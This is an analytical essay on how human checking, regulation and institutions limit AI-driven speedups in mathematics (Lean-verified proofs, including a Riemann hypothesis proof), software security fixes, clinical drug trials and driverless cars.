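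The exponents matter much more to anyone who wants to slow AI down. Suppose a law made companies wait 60 to 90 days after each doubling, in the spirit of Amodei's proposal. In the accelerating case, the tenth doubling takes 3.4 months, and the wait would add 57% to 86% to that time. The same wait would add 5% to 7% in the slowing case, where the tenth doubling takes three and a half years.

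## Mathematical proofs and software repairs

Mathematics depends on thought even more than AI research does, since it requires no large training runs. Software repair is also desk work, but a repair protects nobody until the program's maintainers have checked it and its users have installed it. In 2026 AI made the thinking easy in both fields. Mathematicians certified a proof of their most famous conjecture within a day, while software flaws piled up faster than maintainers could fix them.

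### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best school students nine hours over two days to solve six problems with full written proofs. In July 2025 an OpenAI model solved five of the six, enough for a gold-medal score. The forecasters Williams cites had given that result a 2.3% chance. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* reports that the model worked under the contest's time limits without internet access or other tools, and that three former medallists graded its proofs at 35 points out of 42. It was a general-purpose reasoning model, according to Scientific American.

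The forecasters may have been unlucky, since about one in 43 events with a 2.3% chance should happen, but later results make bad luck harder to believe. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten research results in fields from coding theory to quantum complexity. The model used about $2,000 worth of computing to find all ten, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems worth $1 million each.

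The Riemann hypothesis is another of the seven. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it implies that the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a known estimate by much more than the square root of *x*. At a workshop in October 2024, the number theorist Andrew Sutherland said that an AI able to prove it was "not one I'd want to meet", according to Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*. In August 2026 Claude tried and failed to prove it, though Anthropic reported progress on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. A proof appeared three months later, and Sutherland was among the first to run its code.

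### 722 manuscripts and a sign error

The largest batch of results came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says each result used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

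OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had ruined an argument in one of them, and that the other two relied on the same construction. Three out of 722 is a very low error rate, but it is only a minimum, because nobody could have read all the manuscripts in a day.

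None of the three came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, says that about 45% of the papers did. That leaves around 400 for people to check. If a referee needs 40 hours for a difficult paper, checking them all would take 16,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work.

### From referees to proof checkers

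Refereeing was a bottleneck long before AI wrote proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees were only 99% certain that the proof was correct. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, the claim that every odd number above five is the sum of three primes. His argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages and had still not been conclusively checked in 2026.

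To check a proof in Lean, a mathematician writes it as code, which breaks down into steps small enough for a short program, the kernel, to test each one against fixed rules. Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving software correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Mathematicians adopted it for proofs they could not trust themselves to check. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, was unsure of one of his own theorems because it had so many interacting parts. He asked Buzzard whether Lean could verify it. A team confirmed the proof with minor corrections and, according to a presentation by Lean (2026), did so "without fully understanding" it.

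Translating human arguments into code was the slow part, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) describes how quickly that changed. In May 2026 Meta published an AI translation of 26 textbooks that was full of errors. In September a swarm of Anthropic's agents correctly translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November Anthropic could do it in 30 hours. The company Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, but human referees had missed them. Helfgott's proof passed its Lean check on 10 November, thirteen years after he announced it.

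Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no written paper. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. The volunteers answered four questions, which Buzzard had set out the week before:

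- *Is the statement right?* Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted its wording.
- *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
- *Does the code prove that statement?* Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches the one in Mathlib exactly.
- *Is the proof valid?* Lean's kernel has had a bug that could let a false proof through, so the volunteers also used checkers that other people had written in other programming languages.

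Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI, appeared on the day of Alpöge's release. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that within about eight hours of the draft going online, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

Once mathematicians accept a proof, its effects can spread immediately, because they don't depend on replacing physical infrastructure such as factories. Alpöge also proved the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions, and number theorists had already derived many results by assuming it. In 1997, for instance, Jean-Marc Deshouillers and three colleagues proved the ternary Goldbach conjecture under that assumption. Alpöge's result immediately made their argument a full proof.

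This is a success for the intelligence premise, and it should trouble pragmatists a little. In 2022, it would have been reasonable to expect slow human refereeing to be one of the things that held AI back in mathematics. But AI translated proofs into a form that could be checked without referees, using a checker and a library that people had spent thirteen years building. Without Mathlib's carefully vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody could have certified the proof in a day.

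### Statements, understanding and choice of questions

Lean can confirm that code proves a statement, but somebody still has to check that it is the right statement. Buzzard's example is a misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that says "natural" instead of "positive" is false, because *a*, *b* and *c* can all be zero. No proof of that version would compile, but a different mistake could turn a hard theorem into a trivially true statement.

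Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard finds about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said that it did. The written proof and the code can also differ. According to Torres, the mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The theorem still holds, but readers can learn little about the written argument from the Lean check.

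Checking a statement is usually far less work than checking a proof, though it can still take a lot of work in new areas. To confirm that Axiom proved the right version of the classification, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate of them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), he and six other specialists welcome a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

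Understanding takes much longer. Written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and a mathematician who read 20 pages a day would need 34 years to finish. AI can help with this too. By 22 November the number theorist Michael Rubinstein had used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a 265-page guide. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that he successfully checked all 175,187 files. But the guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions that it does not prove. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

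Whether this slows mathematics depends on whether people or AI do the next piece of work. A person needs to understand a proof to build on its ideas, whereas an AI can use any theorem in the library and search 17 million lines of code for a useful step. If AI does most of the research, human understanding could fall decades behind without delaying new theorems. Many mathematicians would consider that a poor kind of progress. Participants in the 2024 workshop did not mind whether a person or a computer solved their favourite problem, but they wanted to read the proof.

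People also still choose most of the questions. OpenAI's model worked on open problems that mathematicians had already posed. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Good questions may become scarcer as AI answers the old ones. Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) quotes Alpöge calling the proof "a loss of a principal guiding light".

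### Flaws found and flaws fixed

AI has become just as productive at finding security flaws in software. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that people and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so any single flaw is no more likely to be exploited than before. But the total number of flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has also doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. Maintainers cannot safely ignore the other 98.6%, because they do not know in advance which flaws attackers will use.

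Fixes have not kept up with the flaws that AI finds. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. The true share may be higher, since a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, and some of the reports were probably recent. Even if five times as many flaws had fixes, nearly four-fifths would still be open.

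After someone finds a flaw, a maintainer still has to reproduce it, decide whether it matters, write or review a fix, and make sure the fix does not break something else. Then the maintainer has to release a new version, and users have to install it. Many widely used programs are open source, meaning that anyone may read and reuse the code, and some have only a few unpaid maintainers. If they can handle ten reports a month and AI sends them fifty, they will be 480 behind after a year, and AI that is better at finding flaws would only put them further behind.

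AI can write both reports and fixes, so the maintainer no longer has to write the fix. But no maintainer has a short, vetted statement of what the program should do in every situation that its users depend on. Tests cover some of those situations, and the maintainer has to use judgement for the rest. A stranger's fix also needs care because an attacker could submit one that quietly adds a new flaw. The maintainer therefore still has to read each fix, and the amount of reading grows in proportion to the number of fixes that AI writes.

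### Microsoft, Bun and GitHub

Microsoft did much better with its own products. It fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the company credits language models for the volume. Microsoft owns the code and the tests, employs the reviewers, and runs the system that delivers updates. It does not have to persuade anyone else to accept a fix, although customers still have to install it, and many businesses test updates first.

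Microsoft is also very rich, so money might explain more of the contrast than ownership does, but the case of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, suggests that money is not the whole explanation. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code to the programming language Rust in 11 days.

That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. Reading them at one line a second would take more than 13 hours, so the engineer cannot have checked the work the way a careful maintainer checks a stranger's fix. But a rewrite has a big advantage because the old program shows what the new one should do, and a programmer can run both on the same tests and compare the results. Hidden differences may remain, and someone with authority over the project has to accept that risk, as Sumner could.

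GitHub, which Microsoft owns, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer did most of the work, with a team in support. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two, roughly three to seven times as long. That comparison relies on the engineer's own estimate, and companies are more likely to publicise a rewrite that worked than one they abandoned. Still, both projects are far larger than anything a single programmer could have done in the same time a few years ago.

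### Who has to accept the result

In all these cases, AI worked out the results quickly. How fast things moved after that depended on who had to check and accept them.

| Work | Who or what checks it | Who has to accept it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Independent proof checkers | Mathematicians who already trust the method | Certified in a day |
| OpenAI's papers without Lean code | Human readers | Other mathematicians | Three withdrawals in a day, with about 400 papers left to check |
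| Flaws in Anthropic's ledger | Each program's maintainers | The maintainers, then every user | 217 recorded fixes for 5,083 flaws |
| Flaws in Microsoft's products | Microsoft | Microsoft, then its customers | More than 1,400 fixes in a month |
| Bun's rewrite | Sumner's project | Sumner's project | 535,000 lines in 11 days |

There seem to be two ways to work quickly. When a result can be checked easily and conclusively, strangers can accept it without trusting whoever produced it. Otherwise, a single owner can decide that the tests are good enough and bear the consequences of a mistake. The flaws in Anthropic's ledger had neither an easy, conclusive check nor a single owner, and Amdahl's law applies fully to them. AI research, which Patel compared with mathematics, has a single owner inside each company but no easy check on its largest training runs.

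Some maintainers will probably let AI do the checking too, and the queue could shrink quickly if AI reviewers build up a good record. A forecaster of rapid change could argue that this will happen soon. More intelligent AI would make the choice easier, but each maintainer still has to make it separately and answer to users if it goes wrong.

Software could also be checked the way mathematics is. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used data-compression program, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, for any file under a gigabyte. The choice of theorem matters here as well, because a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this one. The AI's version passed zlib's ordinary tests too, which rules that out. Programs that use the old zlib won't benefit from the proof until their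 maintainers switch to the new version.

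## New medicines and clinical trials

No program can check a medicine the way Lean checks a proof, because nobody has a full set of rules for the human body. To find out whether a drug works, developers have to give it to people and wait. AI 2027 and *Machines of Loving Grace* both forecast cures for most diseases within a few years of powerful AI. How plausible that is depends on why trials take so long, because cleverer researchers could remove some causes of delay but not others.

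### From target to approval

Drug developers usually start with a target, such as a protein that a disease depends on, and look for a molecule that acts on it. They test promising candidates in the laboratory and in animals. Phase I trials then look for a safe dose in a few dozen people, Phase II trials look for signs that the drug helps patients, and Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. Finally, a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, decides whether the company may sell the drug.

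Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated what each stage requires, mainly from trial contracts and FDA records covering 2000 to 2018:

| Stage | Months until the next stage begins | Share of drugs that go on | Average trials per drug | Cash cost per drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 | 68% | None in people | $12 million |
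| Phase I | 17 | 60% | 2, with 51 people each | $7 million |
| Phase II | 27 | 36% | 2, with 235 people each | $21 million |
| Phase III | 26 | 66% | 3, with 630 people each | $89 million |
| FDA review | 16 | 88% | None | $3 million |

The stages add up to 9.8 years, and 8.5% of candidates pass all of them. Other estimates are less favorable. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* estimates about 10.5 years from the start of Phase I to approval, compared with 7.2 years in the table. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* puts the share of Phase I drugs that reach the market at 6.7%, about half of what the table implies.

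Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with four for discovery and animal testing and eight for human trials and review. If AI cut the first four years to zero, development would still take eight years, making it 1.5 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law in which AI speeds up only a third of the process.

The saving in money could be larger. Laboratory and animal work makes up only 7% of the cash a company spends on one successful drug, but 40% of the full cost of $879 million, which also covers failed candidates and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. If AI made that work free, the same budget would pay for about 1.7 times as many drugs.

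### More drugs without a shorter wait

AI could also increase the number of new drugs without making any of them arrive sooner, just as a distillery that fills twice as many barrels must still wait ten years to sell the extra ten-year-old whisky.

Most of the potential gain is in Phase II, where only 28% of drugs succeed. At Norstella's rates, 47 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase I go on to Phase II, 13 reach Phase III, and six or seven reach patients. If AI doubled the Phase II success rate by choosing better candidates, about 13 would reach patients. Perfect choices would raise the number to 100, a 15-fold increase. Neither improvement would shorten the time each drug spends in trials.

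More successes in Phase II would also mean more Phase III trials. With the trial sizes in the table, the original 13 drugs need about 25,000 patients for Phase III, and twice as many drugs would need about 50,000. There are patients to fill these trials. According to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the US health department, fewer than 5% of cancer patients receive treatment in a trial, though more than 70% are willing to. But someone has to find them, explain the trial and enrol them at a participating hospital.

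### Teslo's case for trial reform

In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (July 2026), Teslo expects regulation and slow, laborious clinical trials to hold medicine back more than ever in the age of AI. She estimates that trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. Spending billions on faster laboratory research does not reduce the time or cost of those trials.

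Her broadest evidence is Eroom's law, named by spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law about computer chips. The number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved roughly every nine years, falling about 80-fold over six decades, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Scientists' tools became far more powerful over the same period. If a lack of knowledge had been the main obstacle, a billion dollars should have bought more drugs as the tools improved.

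This shows that better science was not enough, though it may still have helped. Developers may have used up the easiest targets, and each new drug has to compete with good older ones. Teslo also notes that the decline seems to have eased in the last decade. She attributes this partly to a shift towards cancer and rare diseases, where regulators often ask for less evidence, and partly to better predictions of which drugs will work, for instance from genetics. AI's supporters expect it to improve such predictions.

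Her individual cases are harder to dismiss. Adaptimmune brought two therapies for rare cancers to market, but the cost of developing them has left the company struggling to survive. Doctors saved an infant known as "baby KJ" with a gene-editing treatment made for him alone. The scientists behind it know how to do the same for other children, but manufacturing the treatments is too expensive, partly because of regulatory requirements.

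Teslo also cites China, whose biotech companies now account for more than half of big Western drug companies' licensing deals, up from none a decade ago. She attributes this growth to faster trials. China has also spent heavily on biotechnology, so faster trials may not be the only cause, but its example makes it hard to argue that trials have to be as slow as they are in the United States.

Slow trials also discourage new research. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, cites a 2015 study of cancer research that estimated that bringing a therapy to market a year sooner increases investment by 7% to 23%. Slow trials also hold back AI, because they delay the human data it needs. Most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from cells and animals, which predict human responses poorly. To design drugs that are almost certain to succeed, an AI would probably need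 results from many more early trials.

### Would better drugs make trials shorter?

Amodei agrees that trials involve needless bureaucracy, but he thinks they are slow in large part because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects. It takes a huge study to distinguish a benefit that small from chance, and regulators then have to decide whether it is worth the harm. Drugs that work very well are quicker to test and easier to approve.

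The statistics support him. Suppose a trial compares two equal groups and counts events such as broken bones. If *h* is the rate of events in the treated group divided by the rate in the other group, the trial needs roughly this many events:

events needed = 31 / (ln *h*)²

For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, a trial must record about 630 fractures if the drug prevents a fifth of fractures (hazard ratio *h* = 0.8), but only 65 if it prevents half. If 2% of untreated people break a bone each year, a trial with 10,000 participants would take three and a half years to test the weaker drug and about five months to test the stronger one, if it worked immediately.

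Safety does not get easier to prove in the same way. If a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one person in 1,000, about 3,000 people have to take it for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, no matter how well the drug works. A harm that takes three years to appear will not show up in a one-year trial.

Amodei speculated in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that, as AI gets better at designing drugs, trials might take a year. Teslo replied that he confuses how likely a trial is to succeed with how long it takes. Her example is osteoporosis. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, and they predict drugs' effects so well that 84% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage trials. Fractures are rare enough that a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, three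 to five years, and $500 million to $1 billion.

The example shows that a predictable success can still take years to prove. But Amodei's original argument was about the size of a drug's effect, which Teslo's distinction leaves out. A drug that reliably prevented a fifth of fractures would pass nearly every well-run trial but would still need an enormous one, while a drug that prevented nearly all fractures could be tested in a smaller one.

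But Amodei's argument becomes weaker as medicine improves. Once a good treatment exists, doctors cannot ethically leave patients with a serious disease untreated, so the next drug often has to be tested against that treatment. The difference in effect is then smaller than it would be against no treatment, so the trial has to be larger. AI could therefore produce a very effective first drug for a disease that is quick to test, but testing the second could still be slow.

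Measuring a surrogate endpoint instead could help with both. This is an early sign, such as bone density, that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. Regulators accept short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. AI could help find such measures, but regulators must also accept them, which took 12 years for bone density. Teslo blames trial data scattered among rival companies, a lack of funding for something that everybody can use once it exists, and an opaque approval process.

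### The Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines are a good test of both arguments, because they worked very well and governments badly wanted them. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence around 10 January 2020. By 13 January, Moderna and researchers at the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design, helped by years of earlier work on related viruses. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March, and a Phase III trial with 30,000 people began in July. The FDA authorised it on 18 December, 340 days after the design was settled, so designing it instantly would have saved less than 1% of the total time.

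According to *Global Trends in R&D* (2021), Covid-19 vaccines took an average of seven months from the start of trials to emergency authorisation, while the median development time for vaccines approved in the previous five years was nine years and four months. This comparison slightly overstates the difference in speed, because emergency authorisation requires less evidence than full approval.

Institutions sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, even though human bodies responded no faster than usual. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work, companies overlapped trial phases that they would normally run one after another, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived. This supports Teslo's argument, because these changes removed years of delay without any increase in intelligence.

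Moderna's vaccine trial also supports Amodei. The vaccine prevented about 94% of cases, so 196 infections among 30,000 people were more than enough to show that it worked. But the FDA also wanted at least half of the volunteers followed for two months after their last dose to check for side effects, and by the end this requirement mattered as much as proof of benefit.

Amodei thinks the vaccines should arguably have been approved in about two months. Moderna's two doses were four weeks apart, so that schedule would have left about a month to watch for harm and no time for a 30,000-person trial. Governments could have chosen it, perhaps by deliberately exposing vaccinated volunteers to the virus. They would have accepted more risk to save lives in 2020, and reasonable people disagree about whether they should have.

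The pandemic is a poor guide to how quickly treatments for most diseases can be tested, though. Covid-19 was common and made people ill within days, and its trials attracted plenty of volunteers. Alzheimer's disease progresses over years, so a two-month trial cannot show whether a drug has slowed it, however urgent the need.

### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

No drug discovered by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Three candidates had reached Phase III or gone beyond it:

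| Drug and condition | What AI did | Results so far | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda), psoriasis | Machine learning and physics-based simulation assessed more than 13,000 compounds | In two Phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on placebo | FDA decision in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine), scarring of the lungs | Generative AI found the target and designed the molecule | In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 ml on the top dose and fell by 20 ml on placebo | Phase III trial with about 320 patients, results expected in October 2029 |
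| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines), severe asthma | AI optimised an antibody | None yet from Phase III | Two Phase III trials with 786 people each, results expected in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Zasocitinib is closest to approval but has the weakest claim to be an AI drug. IntuitionLabs' *AI drug discovery FDA approvals* traces it to physics-based modelling that began around 2016, aimed at a target researchers already understood. The head of research at Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the compound in 2020, rejects the phrase "first AI-approved drug". Zasocitinib's trials still illustrate Amodei's point, since 16 weeks are enough when a drug works this well and its effect is visible on the skin.

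Rentosertib is a much better test of what AI can invent. Its early results are encouraging, but a trial of 71 patients, split between several doses and a placebo, is too small to show much about a disease that people live with for years.

Sceptics have a fair case. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports on a scientific review that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". The review found that AI has become good at identifying drug candidates, but that these have the same problems in Phase II as other drugs. One of the review's authors, writing in the Timmerman Report, argues that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded in a field whose data suited AI unusually well. The data are much poorer for most of the questions that bear on whether a drug helps a patient. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*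 (Bilodeau, 2026) adds that AI drugs have tended to do better than others in Phase I, but that this advantage may not last. Verge Genomics' AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS failed in an early trial.

It is too soon, however, to tell whether AI picks better drugs. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) cites a count of 75 drugs and vaccines from AI-focused companies that had entered trials. At the usual rate, about five would eventually win approval, many of them not until the 2030s. Even if AI had raised the Phase II success rate from 28% to 40%, it would take roughly 115 completed Phase II programmes to show this with reasonable confidence. The lack of approvals is therefore weak evidence about whether AI picks better drugs, but it does count against promises that AI would have shortened the whole process by now.

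### Rules, contracts and simulated patients

The US health department's plan identifies several delays that have little to do with science. On average, 380 days pass between a company's request for a first meeting with the FDA and its application to test a drug in people. The FDA then has 30 days to object. Ethics review and contract negotiations with hospitals can add up to 13 months before the first patient enrols. In Australia, trials can begin fewer than 70 days after a company submits its final protocol. An ethics committee there approves most early trials, and the company notifies the regulator, which can still inspect or stop them. The FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) says Phase I trials take up to two years in the United States, compared with nine months in China.

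Some of these delays are unintended. Companies often don't know how much manufacturing data the FDA wants before a first human trial, so they collect too much to be safe. The agency has now published clearer requirements, which HHS thinks could save 6 to 12 months. The FDA is also considering a rule that would require a single ethics board to review a trial for all participating hospitals. In September the FDA (2026) opened a pilot programme in which research institutions help companies prepare their applications and the agency reviews each part as it arrives.

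Draft guidance puts more emphasis on approving a drug after one strong Phase III trial plus supporting evidence, rather than the traditional two trials. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) notes that the draft doesn't explicitly make one trial the default, and that the FDA has already approved many new drugs this way. Companies also often run their Phase III trials at the same time, so dropping one would reduce costs and patient numbers more than it would save time.

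Kapoor and colleagues ask what the obstacles are to testing drugs by simulation. So far regulators have mainly used simulation to replace animal tests. Under another FDA draft, companies could use mathematical models of a drug and a disease, instead of animal studies, to choose the starting dose for a first human trial. The agency also wants to require fewer animal tests. A government research programme called CATALYST is funding models that predict a drug's safety and benefits before anyone takes it, but neither this programme nor the FDA's proposals would let a company skip Phase III trials.

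KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials, aim to improve success of human studies* reports that AI companies are already running virtual trials to help drug makers plan real ones. Novartis lost $30 billion in market value in 2026 when its drug for a rare muscular dystrophy failed a late-stage trial. A simulation that predicted such failures would be worth a lot of money to drug makers even if no regulator accepted it as evidence.

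Replacing human trials is much harder because people will trust a simulator only after it has correctly predicted the results of real trials. That could happen fairly soon for drugs that resemble existing ones. For a treatment that works in a completely new way, there are no similar drugs to base predictions on, and the great cures in Amodei's forecast would often be of this kind.

AI can also help with the practical work of trials by drafting applications, choosing hospitals and matching patients to trials. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski that he fears AI will only help with easy tasks, such as statistics and writing documents for the FDA, and not with the hard work of negotiating with hundreds of sites, enrolling patients and monitoring the data. He may underrate future AI agents, which could handle much of the correspondence. But a hospital's lawyers still have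 to sign the contract, and Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) argues that AI-driven efficiency inside the FDA cannot remove delays caused by the regulatory process itself.

### Biological, statistical and chosen delays

| Delay | Kind | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| The body responds slowly, or harm appears late | Biological | Early measurements that reliably predict the outcome |
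| Too few events to prove a benefit | Statistical | Stronger drugs, or participants at higher risk |
| Too few people to reveal a rare side effect | Statistical | Larger trials, or close monitoring after approval |
| Unneeded data, repeated reviews and slow contracts | Chosen | New rules and standard agreements |
| Slow recruitment | Mostly chosen | More hospitals taking part, and less work for doctors who refer patients |

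Statistical delays also depend partly on regulators, who decide how much doubt to accept. But accepting a 10% chance of a false alarm instead of 5% would reduce the number of events a trial needs by only about a fifth. Testing a drug that prevented 40% of fractures instead of 20% would reduce it by four-fifths.

In rentosertib's Phase III trial, each patient takes the drug or a placebo for one year, but the results will come about 37 months after the first dose. Recruitment presumably takes up most of the other 25 months. The trial has 47 centres for about 320 patients, or roughly seven patients per centre. If each centre could enrol its seven patients within three months, the results might arrive in under a year and a half. Recruitment is also slow in Generate's asthma trials, where the first patient started in January 2026 and the company does not expect full enrolment until the first half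 of 2028.

In these two cases, better-organised hospitals could probably save more time than better drug design, because neither biology nor the molecule causes the largest delay. Some of that delay is unavoidable, since patients with the right condition can be hard to find and are free to refuse.

Amodei forecasts cures for most major diseases between 2031 and 2036, and faster trials would give AI more time to discover them. A drug that spends eight years in trials and review has to enter Phase I by 2028 to reach patients in 2036. If reform halved that time, it could enter as late as 2032. If trials and review took about one year, which Amodei considers possible, it could enter as late as 2035.

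## Driverless cars

In 1995 a computer steered a car most of the way across America, yet more than thirty years later nearly everyone still drives themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to be slowest where errors do the most harm, and driving seems to fit that pattern well. But the delay supports the pragmatists only if the cars could already drive well and something else held them back, such as regulators, a shortage of vehicles, missing maps or public distrust. If the cars drove too badly, they needed better AI.

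### From the autobahn to paid rides

Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich built a Mercedes that drove to Denmark and back in 1995, mostly by itself. The same year, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University rode in a minivan from Pittsburgh to San Diego. They worked the pedals, and a computer steered for 98% of the 2,849 miles.

That left about 50 miles of human steering, which is a lot. Human drivers in the cities Waymo serves have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. A car that handles everything over that distance except one situation, and injures someone in it, is only as safe as an average driver. Most of the work since 1995 has gone into those rare situations.

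In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and none completed eight miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. Google started its own project in 2009 and later renamed it Waymo. In 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of its cars, and in December 2018 Waymo began charging passengers near Phoenix, usually with an employee at the wheel.

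Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company served 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026. Waymo maps each city in detail before it opens there, but mapping is probably not holding back its expansion, since it added eleven areas in about two years.

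### Five forecasts that failed

| Forecast | What happened | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Sergey Brin, 2012: ordinary people will ride in driverless cars within five years | Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020 | Capability |
| Ford, 2016: a mass-produced robotaxi in 2021 | Ford closed its driverless venture, Argo AI, in 2022 | Capability and cost |
| General Motors, 2017: its subsidiary Cruise will run a large service in dense cities in 2019 | Cruise began paid driverless rides in 2022 and lost its California permits in 2023 | Capability, then trust |
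| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars within two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | Waymo gave a little over 70,000 rides a day in November 2026 | Mostly capability |
| Elon Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with employees on board | Capability |

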